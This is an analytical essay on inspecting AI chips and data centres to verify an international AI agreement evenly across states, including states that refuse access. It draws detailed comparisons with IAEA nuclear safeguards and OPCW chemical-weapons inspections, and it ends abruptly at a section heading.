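# Inspecting AI compute evenly across states, including those that refuse access

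## What would be inspected, and what equal treatment means

Inspecting AI compute is a proposed way to check whether states are keeping an international agreement on artificial intelligence. AI compute means the specialised chips that companies and governments use to train and run large AI models, and the data centres that house those chips. Inspectors would count the chips, establish what they are being used for, and compare the findings with what the state has declared. No international body does this yet. Inspectorates for nuclear material and chemical weapons have existed for decades, and an AI inspectorate would face two difficulties they have met. States do not all accept inspection on the same terms, and some governments keep inspectors out.

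### Chips, data centres and training

An AI chip is a processor that carries out a very large number of simple calculations at once. The best-known kind, the graphics processing unit (GPU), was originally designed for drawing images on a screen. AI researchers took it up around 2010 to 2012 (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). Gaming computers also contain GPUs. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, an early design for monitoring compute, Shavit (2023) distinguishes data-centre chips from consumer ones by how much faster they exchange data with one another.

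Those links matter because chips that train a model together have to keep pooling their results, and slow links would leave them waiting. A model is a huge set of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, a developer runs a batch of data through the model, measures the error, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. A run that occupies 10,000 chips for 100 days would take a single chip about 2,700 years. Developers pay for such runs because more compute has reliably given them better models. Sastry and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months, while the computing power a dollar buys took two years or more to double. Developers made up the difference mostly by buying more chips.

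The chips are in data centres, along with the network, cooling and power supply. The research group Epoch AI tracks the largest sites through satellite images and building permits. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing hardware at New Carlisle, Indiana, could draw about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, while the city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. These estimates are rough, with about four in five falling within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that the group compares sites with different chips in H100 equivalents, where one unit is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports Epoch's estimate that the world's stock of AI compute had passed 15 million units by January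 2026.

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why a government could control compute more easily than the other ingredients of AI. Large sites are conspicuous. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can easily copy published data or code. Officials can count chips and look up their performance. Very few companies make the most advanced chips. They also note that a builder could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, although nobody had shown this for an AI supercomputer when the paper appeared. Finding a data centre also doesn't establish what it is being used for.

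That last limit is the reason for sending inspectors. Shavit points out that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime take the same hardware and differ at most in the code and the data, so overhead photographs can't tell them apart. He proposes that chips save occasional snapshots of the weights in their memory. Inspectors would read these snapshots from a random sample of chips and match them against the developer's records of its training runs.

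Inspecting compute would mostly miss small-scale work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, covers only computing that would occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months, because checking anything much smaller would mean intruding on ordinary computers. Once a forbidden model exists, its owner can copy the weights without leaving a trace. Inspectors can monitor the making of large models and their use by large numbers of people, but they can hardly track where a finished model goes.

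### Three states with a claim on one data centre

The host state is the state where the chips are located. The company that owns the chips may be based in a second state, and the customer who rents them over the internet in a third. At Sines in Portugal, for instance, the British company Nscale has agreed to supply Microsoft with more than 66,000 Nvidia chips from late 2027 (The Next Web, 2026). Portugal is the host state, Britain is the owner's home state, and the United States is the customer's.

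International law lets each of them claim some authority. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that a state may regulate what happens on its soil under the territorial principle, and its own people and companies abroad under the nationality principle. They counted 775 data-centre projects outside the United States, using public information up to the third quarter of 2024, and found that American companies operated 18% of them by number and 48% by investment value. An operator runs the site or sells cloud services from it, and is often but not always the owner. The shares are uncertain because the researchers could identify no operator for 53% of the projects. They also warn that a legal claim does not guarantee control, which depends on the government's power to enforce the claim, the company's cooperation and existing agreements.

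It is sometimes hard to tell which state a customer belongs to. Nscale rents more than 2,000 advanced chips at a site in Norway to a company called Spring (SG) Pte Ltd. Spring is a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, according to Morales (2026) in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*. Nscale's filings for an American stock listing did not mention ByteDance directly, and an inspector reading the customer list would have seen the name of a Singapore firm. Owners can be just as hard to place. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* describes a plan for about 36,000 chips under a cloud company whose holding company is in the Cayman Islands. The cloud company says its customers neither own the chips nor have any claim over them.

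Only the host state can lawfully let inspectors into the building. The owner's home state can order the company to hand over logs and customer lists, and the customer's state can order the customer to show how it trained a model. An agreement that bound only host states would give inspectors access to the building but might leave the most useful records with a company whose government never signed.

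Assigning sites to their host states would also skew the count. The Chinese company Tencent has agreed to lease about 6,000 Nvidia chips at an Nscale site in Indonesia, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance*, which relays a Financial Times report. Reuters, in *Les accords conclus par Nscale en Chine dans le domaine de l'IA*, could not immediately verify the report. If inspectors count by host, those chips add to Indonesia's inspections and leave China's unchanged. Counting by customer is also difficult, because tenants change and one site may serve many at once. A site's host state doesn't change, which is a good practical reason to count by host and to treat the other two states as sources of records.

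### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors check whether a state's declaration is correct and complete, and both tests carry over to AI. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the state had to declare. Suppose a government declares ten data centres with 400,000 chips. Inspectors can test correctness by visiting the ten sites, counting the chips, and checking what they have been running. Completeness is harder to test because inspectors have no list of undeclared sites to visit.

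Baker and colleagues adapted a framework from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate, for AI compute. In their version, a declaration can be incomplete in two ways. A state that declares ten sites may have a hidden eleventh, or it may run an unreported job on some nights at one of the ten. A state that cheats will choose whichever route is least likely to be discovered, so strict checks at the declared sites add little if a hidden site would go unnoticed.

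*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets the standard at accounting for nearly all AI chips and verifying that each is doing something harmless. The share left unaccounted for has to be very small. If inspectors accounted for 99% of a world stock of 15 million H100 equivalents, they would miss 150,000, which is more than the roughly 100,000 in the world's largest data centre in September 2024, by Epoch AI's figures.

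### Consent, and four ways to refuse

A state has to admit inspectors only if it has agreed to do so or the UN Security Council has required it to. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty generally creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent. The Security Council is an exception because UN members agree in the Charter to carry out its decisions. But China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto such a decision, and most of the large AI sites that Epoch tracks are in the United States. The United States and China can therefore be legally required to admit inspectors only if they agree to it. States sometimes agree to inspections when they get something in return. Shavit cites the START treaties, under which Russia let American inspectors make random checks on its missiles in exchange for certainty that the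 United States was keeping to the same limits.

A government can keep inspectors out without breaking any rule by never joining. Inspectors then have no declaration to test, and other states have only what they can learn from outside.

A state can also join the treaty but leave out some of its sites. Some treaties permit this. Certain nuclear agreements, for example, let a state choose which facilities to offer for inspection, so the omission is lawful and everyone knows about it. If the treaty required the state to declare the site, the omission is concealment. Other states might not know that it has refused access, so they have no incident to protest.

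Blocking a particular visit, by contrast, is easy to observe, because a guard turns an inspector away at the gate on a known date. It is harder to know what to infer from the refusal. A data centre contains things worth protecting, among them model weights, customers' data and perhaps military work, so a government that is complying with the treaty might still refuse entry. Baker and colleagues note that a regime could presume a violation from the refusal, as nuclear non-proliferation practice does, or could define the refusal as a procedural violation in its own right. If the penalty for blocking a visit is lighter than the penalty for being caught cheating, cheats will block visits, but an equal penalty would punish an honest state protecting a secret as if it had cheated.

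Lastly, a government can withdraw access it once gave, either by leaving the treaty or by staying in it and ceasing to cooperate. Inspectors keep their old records, but records of AI compute go out of date quickly. Epoch's estimate for New Carlisle rose from 300,000 H100 equivalents in September 2025 to 690,000 in March 2026, so an inventory taken in September would have missed more than half of the site's compute by March.

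### Four meanings of non-discrimination

Equal treatment under an inspection regime can reasonably mean four things, which are hard to achieve together. It can mean that every state accepts the same duties, that similar sites get the same notice, access and tests, that similar violations have the same chance of being discovered wherever they happen, or that similar breaches bring the same consequences.

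Suppose one state has 10 data centres and another has 200, all of the same size, and the treaty gives each state five visits a year to five different sites drawn at random. Both states have the same duties, and inspectors follow the same procedure at every site, but a given site has a 50% chance of a visit within the year in the first state and a 2.5% chance in the second. With a fresh draw every year, a site waits an average of two years for its first visit in the first state and forty years in the second, while a training run lasts months.

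Inspectors could instead visit 10% of the sites in each state every year. Each site would then have the same 10% chance of a visit, and if a visit always exposes a violation, a forbidden run inside one data centre would be equally likely to be found in either state. But the small state would receive one visit a year and the large one twenty, and the large state's government will say, accurately, that it admits inspectors twenty times as often as its neighbour. Appealing to equal duties does not settle the matter, because "five visits a year" and "a tenth of all sites" are both rules that apply to every state in the same words. The chances of detection also differ if the forbidden run is spread over five sites. One visit then has a 50% chance of finding it in the small state, while twenty visits have about a 41% chance in the large one.

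Even when the number of visits is not in dispute, the same inspection procedure can have different odds of detecting a violation. Shavit notes that many chips already in use lack the security features his scheme relies on, so the same inspection would catch less at a site with older chips. Epoch makes a similar trade-off in its own tracking, using different rules for different countries to keep its coverage globally balanced. Most of the sites it follows are in the United States, so it applies a lower size threshold to sites elsewhere.

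Equal penalties also deter states unequally when their odds of being caught differ. In the earlier example of five visits to each state, suppose the treaty sets a fine of 100 million dollars for a forbidden run in a single data centre. The expected fine would be 50 million dollars a year in the small state and 2.5 million in the large one. To deter both equally, the treaty would have to fine the large state 2 billion dollars for the same breach.

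## Nuclear safeguards and their classes of state

The IAEA has inspected nuclear plants since the 1960s, but never on the same terms in every state. What its inspectors may see depends on the kind of agreement a state has with the agency, and that depends mostly on the state's status under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The treaty recognises China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a bomb before 1967. Every other state that joins promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and lets the IAEA verify this through checks known as safeguards.

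### Three kinds of agreement

A state that joins the NPT without nuclear weapons must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement. According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, the treaties on nuclear-weapon-free zones and the treaty banning nuclear weapons also require members without nuclear weapons to conclude safeguards agreements. A comprehensive agreement covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, on its territory or elsewhere under its control. The state reports its stock of plutonium, uranium and thorium and every later change to it, and inspectors compare these records with what they can count, weigh and sample. In 2025 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, 182 of which had a comprehensive agreement, according to *国際原子力機関（ＩＡＥＡ）による「２０２５年版保障措置声明」の公表* (2026), a summary of the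 IAEA's latest annual Safeguards Statement by Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority.

Even a comprehensive agreement has gaps. A state may take material out of safeguards to fuel a submarine, because the NPT forbids nuclear explosives but not other military uses of nuclear energy. On routine visits, inspectors go only to agreed points inside declared plants, so they do not visit a workshop that makes enrichment machines but holds no uranium. The IAEA can ask for a special inspection when a state's information is inadequate, but it has rarely done so.

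India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and they have item-specific agreements, which cover only the plants, material or equipment they list. Items are often listed because a foreign supplier would not sell a reactor or its fuel without inspection. The IAEA's general rules for such agreements, reprinted in a collection by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), bind a state only as far as its own agreement incorporates them. Inspectors have no access to anything an agreement does not list. In Israel, for example, they can visit the small research reactor at Soreq but not the reactor at Dimona, which outside experts widely believe made the plutonium for Israel's weapons.

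The five nuclear-weapon states have voluntary offer agreements. Each state lists facilities that the IAEA may inspect, and the agency selects a few of them. Its inspectors therefore never see military plants, civilian plants left off the list, or listed plants that the agency did not select. The state can also withdraw material from safeguards. ONR's *Withdrawals for 2025 (from 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2025)*, a list from Britain's nuclear regulator, includes a notification for five grams of uranium for laboratory analysis. Britain's withdrawals that year involved radiation shielding and small quantities for uses such as research and calibrating instruments. These withdrawals are harmless, but a comprehensive agreement gives a state much less freedom to remove material.

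The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), a report to the agency's Board of Governors, sets out what IAEA staff try to detect under each kind of agreement. Under a comprehensive agreement, they look for diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared plants, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. Under an item-specific agreement, they look for diversion or misuse of the listed items. In a nuclear-weapon state, they look only for material removed from the selected facilities in breach of the agreement. The IAEA therefore tests declarations for completeness as well as correctness only in states with comprehensive agreements.

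### The Additional Protocol

Even in states with comprehensive agreements, it was hard to check that declarations were complete. Iraq had such an agreement in the 1980s, and inspectors regularly visited its declared sites while it worked on a weapons programme at others. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the IAEA's Board confirmed the agency's right to make sure that all nuclear material in such states was under safeguards. In 1997 the Board approved a model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors better means of checking for undeclared material.

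A state that accepts the protocol reports on its whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to nuclear waste, and on related work that involves no nuclear material, such as making parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors can ask to enter these places, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for another building on a site they are already visiting. They can also wipe surfaces and have a laboratory test the samples for traces of uranium or plutonium. The protocol does not change what the safeguards agreement covers, and the NPT does not require any state to accept it.

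The IAEA's annual conclusions differ by class of state. For a state with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol, the IAEA may eventually reach what it calls the broader conclusion, that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. For a state with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol, it concludes only that the material the state declared remained in peaceful activities. Its conclusion for nuclear-weapon states is narrower still and covers only the material it had under safeguards in selected facilities, except any that the state withdrew as its agreement allows.

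A state can miss the broader conclusion through no fault of its own. In *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (2026), a statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, the European Union regretted that the IAEA had again been unable to draw this conclusion for Ukraine. Conditions outside Ukraine's control, during Russia's war against it, keep inspectors from checking certain material that Ukraine had declared. The IAEA found nothing there to cause concern, but it withholds the conclusion because the conclusion depends on what inspectors were able to verify.

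### Small quantities protocols

Many states have almost no nuclear material, and inspecting them every year would waste time. In 1974 the IAEA standardised a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the operative provisions of a comprehensive safeguards agreement for such a state. Under the original text, the state did not have to send an opening inventory and the IAEA could not make routine inspections. The state also did not have to describe the design of a new facility until six months before bringing nuclear material into it.

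Under the original small quantities protocol, the IAEA had to take a state's word that it held little nuclear material. In 2005 the Board called this protocol a weakness in the safeguards system and approved a new text, which requires states to provide an inventory of their material and earlier notice of new facilities, and allows inspections. But the IAEA could not impose the new text without each state's agreement, and some states kept the old version for two decades while the agency went on drawing conclusions about them.

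For 2024, the IAEA stopped drawing safeguards conclusions for states that still had the original protocol. In a document for its 2025 General Conference, it explained that the old text limited its verification too severely, and that a great deal of time had passed since the Board's decision. It had drawn conclusions for all 189 states under safeguards in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. For 2024 it drew them for 175 of 190 states, leaving out the 15 with the original protocol. It left them out because it had decided that its right to inspect them was too limited for it to vouch for them, not because it had caught them doing anything wrong.

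Some states have since changed their terms. Fiji, Mongolia, Oman and Sierra Leone amended their protocols in 2024, while Bolivia and Saudi Arabia gave theirs up. In 2025 Grenada, Kyrgyzstan, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines and Zambia amended theirs, according to Sada El-Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the latest Statement. That left 11 states still on the old terms. It is hard to know how much the missing conclusions influenced these changes, since the IAEA had been pressing for them for years and many other states had already made them.

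Saudi Arabia's case is the most instructive, because it kept the original protocol while building its first research reactor. An exemption for states with little nuclear material has to end when a state no longer qualifies, and under the original protocol inspectors depended on the state to tell them when that happened. A similar exemption for states with few AI chips would go out of date sooner, since a single large data centre can be built in a year or two.

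### What the inspectors covered in 2025

The counts for 2025 are in the table, which follows the Nuclear Regulation Authority's summary.

| States under safeguards in 2025 | Number | What the IAEA concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained in peaceful activities |
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation continuing | 63 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
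| Comprehensive agreement, no Additional Protocol | 32 | Declared material remained in peaceful activities |
| Iran | 1 | The same, but only for sites unaffected by the attacks of June 2025 |
| Comprehensive agreement with the original small quantities protocol | 11 | None |
| Voluntary offer agreement | 5 | Material under safeguards in selected facilities remained in peaceful activities, or the state withdrew it as agreed |
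| Item-specific agreement | 3 | Listed material and items remained in peaceful activities |

The IAEA reached its strongest finding for 75 of 190 states, or about two in five. It drew some conclusion for 179, but that count includes both France, where the conclusion covers only a few selected plants, and Japan, where it covers all nuclear material.

The table also leaves out the states where inspectors did no work, including North Korea. Three other NPT members had not brought a comprehensive agreement into force by the end of 2025. Guinea and Somalia did so in 2026, as the EU noted in its statement to the Board. Adding them to the 190 gives 192 states.

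Sada El-Balad reports that the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025 at more than 1,400 nuclear facilities and smaller locations that hold nuclear material. That is about two per location on average, though they are not evenly distributed. Much of the monitoring happens when no inspectors are present. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports the year's totals from a video the IAEA showed at a conference in Vienna in November 2026. The agency maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals, collected nearly 1,000 samples and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images.

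Inspectors' time is the scarcest resource in nuclear safeguards. In 2023, IAEA inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days in the field at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International. An even split would give each location about 11 days, which is far too few for a plant that handles plutonium by the tonne and far too many for a university laboratory, so the IAEA needs some rule for dividing the days.

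### A ceiling on inspectors' time

Part of that rule is in the model text for comprehensive agreements, INFCIRC/153, which the IAEA drew up in 1970 and 1971. Industrial states without nuclear weapons, including West Germany and Japan, worried that inspectors would disrupt work at their plants. Paragraph 80 of the model limits how much routine inspection each plant can receive in a year.

The ceilings are in person-days, each of which is one inspector at a plant for up to eight hours in one day. They also use a unit called the effective kilogram, which weights material by how useful it would be for a bomb. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. The figure for uranium depends on its enrichment, which is the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. At enrichments of 1% or more, it is the weight in kilograms times the square of the enrichment, so ten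 tonnes of uranium enriched to 20% come to 10,000 × 0.2², or 400 effective kilograms.

For a reactor or a sealed store, the model allows one sixth of a person-year, or 50 person-days. For other plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the ceiling is

30 × √E person-days a year,

where E is the plant's inventory or its annual throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is larger. At E = 400 the square root is 20 and the ceiling is 600 person-days. At E = 1,600 the square root is 40 and the ceiling is 1,200. The ceiling for such a plant never falls below 450 person-days, which is what the formula gives at E = 225. All remaining plants, such as those making ordinary reactor fuel, get 100 person-days plus 0.4 for each effective kilogram. These three rules apply above five effective kilograms; a plant with less gets at most one routine inspection a year.

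The larger plant thus has four times as much material as the smaller one but can receive only twice as much inspection, up to 0.75 person-days per effective kilogram compared with 1.5. A plant with 50 effective kilograms gets no such discount, and its ceiling is 450 person-days, or nine per effective kilogram. The operator of a small plutonium plant has some reason to complain, even though the rule is worded the same for everyone.

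One argument for the square root is that much of an inspector's work grows slowly with the size of the plant. Checking the books takes longer when there are more entries, but a camera over a doorway needs the same servicing whether ten containers pass beneath it or a thousand. But the amount of plutonium a thief or a government needs for a bomb does not grow with the plant. The IAEA uses a figure of eight kilograms, which is 2% of the smaller plant's stock and 0.5% of the larger one's.

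Suppose both plants keep their plutonium in one-kilogram cans, and someone replaces eight cans at each plant with dummies. At the plant with 400 cans, inspectors who test 100 at random have about a 90% chance of picking at least one dummy. If twice the time lets them test 200 cans at the plant with 1,600, their chance is about 66%. They would have to test 400 to reach 90%. Real inspectors also have seals, cameras and the plant's own records, so the odds at an actual plant would differ. But a square-root rule tends to favour the large plant unless other measures make up the difference.

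The formula applies to each plant separately, so a country's total inspection ceiling depends on how it divides its nuclear material among plants. A state with 1,600 effective kilograms in a single plant has a ceiling of 1,200 person-days. If it spreads the same amount over four equal plants, each has a ceiling of 600, for a total of 2,400. A big programme can therefore receive more or less inspection than several small ones combined. Anyone adapting the formula for data centres would first have to decide whether to calculate E for each building or for the whole state.

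### The dispute over fitting inspections to each state

Inspectors can use fewer days than the ceiling allows. INFCIRC/153 requires the IAEA to keep routine inspections to the minimum that still works, taking account of factors such as the form of the material and the character of the state's fuel cycle. For a long time, IAEA staff did this with a checklist, the Safeguards Criteria, which set out the activities for each type of plant. Similar reactors therefore got similar treatment wherever they were. But inspectors could complete the whole list at every declared plant without considering how that particular state might try to get a bomb.

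In 2001 the IAEA began to plan differently for some states, using an approach it later named the state-level concept. The staff consider the state as a whole and work out each route it could take to obtain material for a weapon. For example, it might remove spent fuel from a declared reactor and extract the plutonium at a hidden plant. They then decide what they would have to detect along each route, choose from the measures the state's agreement already permits, and write an annual plan. A country with no reprocessing plant could end up with fewer visits to its reactors than the checklist would have required, and more attention to signs that somebody was building one.

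By 2014 the agency had plans of this kind for 53 states, all with an Additional Protocol and a broader conclusion. It wanted to extend them to all other states, partly because over five years it had taken on 14% more nuclear material and 136 more facilities and other locations without a matching increase in its resources.

Several governments were uneasy about the concept, and in September 2012 the General Conference, in which all IAEA members sit, asked the Secretariat (the agency's staff) for a report on it. The report, issued in August 2013, raised more questions than it settled, and six technical meetings with member states followed in the first seven months of 2014. Russia led the critics. It argued that using state-specific factors would invite political judgement, because if inspectors could treat two similar plants differently based on the countries they are in, someone would have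 to decide which differences between the countries justified it. The IAEA's use of information from third parties added to the worry, since a state's rivals have an interest in what they hand over.

The Secretariat replied in August 2014 with the supplementary document, whose official number is GOV/2014/41. It restricted the staff to six factors and declared the list exhaustive:

- the type of safeguards agreement and the conclusion the IAEA has drawn for the state
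- the state's nuclear fuel cycle and related technical capabilities
- the technical capabilities of the national or regional system that accounts for nuclear material
- the IAEA's ability to use particular safeguards measures in the state
- the nature and scope of the state's cooperation with the IAEA
- the IAEA's experience of applying safeguards there

The Secretariat said that analysts trace the possible routes to a weapon without judging whether a government intends to follow any of them. It promised to consult each state, to create no new rights or duties, and to keep checking outside information before relying on it. It also denied that the aim was to shift inspections from one group of states to another.

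The closed list was a serious answer, since it prevents the staff from adding inspections because a government is undemocratic or on bad terms with its neighbours. The staff can also largely establish the second and third factors from technical facts. The fifth is harder to defend on those grounds, because two officials could look at the same slow replies from a ministry and disagree about whether it was uncooperative or short of staff. The first factor has a different problem. It makes the IAEA's own earlier conclusion a ground for inspecting less, and fewer inspections make the agency less likely to find an error in that conclusion.

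The reply does not offer outsiders a way to check the result. The plan for each state is an internal document, so a government that suspects it is getting more inspections than a similar neighbour can't compare the two plans and has to rely on the Secretariat's own quality controls. There are good reasons for keeping the plans confidential, one being that a cheating state could use them to avoid detection. But confidentiality also means that states have to trust the staff to treat them evenly, and Russia said it lacked that trust.

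Laura Rockwood, a former senior IAEA lawyer who helped write the Additional Protocol, defended the concept in the journal *Arms Control Today* in 2014. She argued that looking at the state as a whole was neither new nor an invention of the staff, and that the existing agreements already provided for it. The history largely supports her. That approach goes back to the early 1990s, and INFCIRC/153 had listed grounds for varying inspections twenty years before that. The checklist also wasn't even-handed in every sense, because it gave similar plants similar visits, and the same visits provide less assurance in a country with many possible hiding places than in one with few.

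Russia's point about discretion and Rockwood's point about the law both have merit, and neither refutes the other. The IAEA carried on with the tailored system. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency, lists 71 states under it in 2024, up from 53 ten years earlier. The EU still supports the concept, but in June 2026 it was still asking for more information about how the IAEA applies it.

### The exemption of the nuclear-weapon states

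Throughout the dispute, the Secretariat promised non-discrimination "for all States with the same type of safeguards agreement". That qualification matters more than the six factors do. Japan can expect the same treatment as Germany, and China the same as France, but nobody promised Japan the same treatment as China.

States without nuclear weapons accept inspection of their whole civilian nuclear industry, while the five nuclear-weapon states choose which facilities to open to inspectors. JAEA reports that the IAEA's conclusions for 2024 covered ten selected facilities in those five states. The agency was inspecting more than 1,300 facilities and other locations that year, so the five states accounted for less than 1% of them, although they operate more than half of the world's power reactors. Governments without nuclear weapons have objected to this disparity since the NPT was under negotiation.

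The usual defence of exempting the five recognised nuclear-weapon states from mandatory safeguards is that safeguards check a promise not to build nuclear weapons, which those states never made. If inspectors found that France had moved plutonium from a power reactor to its weapons programme, they would have found something the NPT does not prohibit. There are few inspectors, and time spent at a French reactor takes them away from plants where diversion would break the treaty. I think this argument is hard to fault as an account of what inspections can detect.

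The nuclear-weapon states made their voluntary offers mainly to win support for the treaty, rather than for detection, by showing that they would accept the commercial burden they were asking others to carry. In the 1960s West Germany, Japan and other industrial states feared that inspections would interrupt production and expose trade secrets, while their American and British competitors faced no inspections. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect American nuclear facilities too, apart from those with direct significance for national security, and Britain made a similar offer within days. The other three nuclear-weapon states followed in later years. With ten facilities under inspection, the burden is now mostly symbolic.

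This exemption would be hard to defend in an AI agreement. The NPT sets different rules for its two classes of state, so it makes some sense to inspect them differently. A limit on training large AI models would presumably also apply to the United States and China, where a breach would matter most. If they could choose which data centres to open to inspection, inspectors would be checking every state's compliance except that of the states with the most chips.

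## Chemical weapons inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. All 193 members, including the United States, Russia and China, accept the same duties. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) make routine visits to commercial plants, many of which they choose by lottery. If one member accuses another of breaking the treaty, inspectors can also carry out a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not.

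### Four classes of plant

The OPCW inspects ordinary industry because many factories could make poison gas or its ingredients. The convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin, mustard gas, and other substances that have almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 mostly contains ingredients that industry uses in modest amounts, such as thiodiglycol, which goes into some inks and can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, a lethal weapon in the First World War that is now used to make plastics.

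The fourth class is "other chemical production facilities", plants that make nothing on the three lists but have equipment that could make listed chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires a state to declare every site that made more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals in the previous year. The threshold is 30 tonnes for a plant making a chemical that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, because sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine and mustard gas contains sulphur. Sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons are exempt.

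These plants are individually the least worrying, but there are thousands of them, and they account for about 70% of industry inspections. The OPCW carried out 241 such inspections a year before the pandemic and picked 169 plants in this class for 2019. An AI inspectorate would have a similar problem, because it would have to cover a large number of commercial sites, nearly all of them harmless.

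The state gets at least 120 hours' notice of a routine visit to one of these plants, and inspectors may stay no longer than 24 hours unless the state agrees to an extension. They check that the plant's activities match the declaration and that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical there. They can take samples, but they see the plant's records only if they and the host state agree that the records would help.

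### Choosing plants by lottery

The annex tells the OPCW's staff to choose plants in the fourth class at random, weighting the choice by a fair geographical spread, what the staff know about each plant, and proposals from member states. Because the choice is random, no operator can be sure of avoiding inspection in a given year, and a government has less reason to suspect that an official singled it out.

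When these inspections began in 2000, the staff drew a state, with equal odds for each, and then drew a plant within it, according to an OPCW presentation. This made a plant far more likely to be drawn in a state with few plants than in one with many, as would a fixed number of visits per state. The staff later switched to a single draw among plants, weighted by location and type.

The current method dates from 2011. For each state, the staff take the plants that inspectors have never visited, rank them by relevance score, and divide them into three equal pools. About 70% of inspections come from the highest-scoring pool, according to the OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023). In the draw for 2022, the median score in that pool was 55, compared with 9 and 1 in the other two. Plants scoring 100 or more made up 22% of the plants open to inspection but 40% of the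 planned inspections.

Within a pool, though, a plant's score hardly affects its chance of inspection. Plants scoring below 10 made up 14% of the top pool in 2022 and 25% of the inspections planned from it. This is probably because the staff form the pools state by state. In a country whose chemical industry is harmless, even the top third of plants can have very low scores, and inspectors still go there because of the geographical weight.

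The third weight has never been used because members have not agreed on how to count their own proposals. The OPCW (2011) therefore described the method as an interim measure, and still did so twelve years later.

A government can read these rules and compare its own inspections with the yearly results, which it can't do with the IAEA's internal plans for each state. Publishing the odds helps a cheat somewhat by showing where inspections are least likely, but it doesn't reveal which plants will be selected. Random selection also produces uneven results by chance. In 2022, states that had declared between 105 and 160 plants were each due to receive between two and nine inspections. A government due to receive nine could reasonably be annoyed, but it could also see that the same process might have given it two.

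### The ceiling on each state

The annex also limits how many inspections a state can receive in a calendar year. For Schedule 3 plants and the fourth class together, the ceiling is three plus 5% of the sites the state has declared in those classes, or 20, whichever is lower. With *n* declared sites, that is

min(3 + 0.05*n*, 20) inspections a year.

A state with 20 sites can therefore receive 3 + 1 = 4 inspections, enough to cover 20% of its sites. For a state with 1,000 sites, the first part of the formula gives 53, so the limit of 20 applies and inspectors can visit only 2%. If inspectors used the whole allowance on a fresh random draw each year, the average wait for a site's first visit would be five years in the small state and fifty in the large one.

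The limit of 20 inspections applies once a state has 340 sites. Beyond that point, a new plant doesn't increase the number of inspections the state can receive, so its other plants are each less likely to be inspected. The nuclear ceiling for a large plant keeps rising with the amount of material, though more slowly. A flat limit protects companies in big industrial countries from constant visits, but it also means that the countries with the most places to hide a weapons plant have the smallest share of their plants inspected. Applied to AI compute, it would favour the United States, which has most of the largest data centres.

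In the OPCW's figures for 2022, the number of plants that the lottery selected in each state closely followed the number open to inspection, with a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. After the staff moved the inspections above each state's ceiling to other states, the correlation fell to 0.89.

The regional shares are also uneven. The table gives the OPCW's figures for 2022, when it had budgeted for only 110 inspections of these plants but analysed a full list of 162. The figures therefore cover the plants selected using the method, rather than those inspectors eventually visited.

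| Regional group | Share of plants open to inspection | Share of planned inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 1% | 1% |
| Asia | 59% | 51% |
| Eastern Europe | 4% | 8% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5% | 8% |
| Western Europe and others, including the United States | 31% | 32% |

A plant in Eastern Europe was thus about twice as likely to be selected as a plant in Asia. The ceiling probably accounts for part of the gap, because it reduces inspections in states with very many plants, and the method has no separate rule for balancing regions.

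### Complaints about the spread

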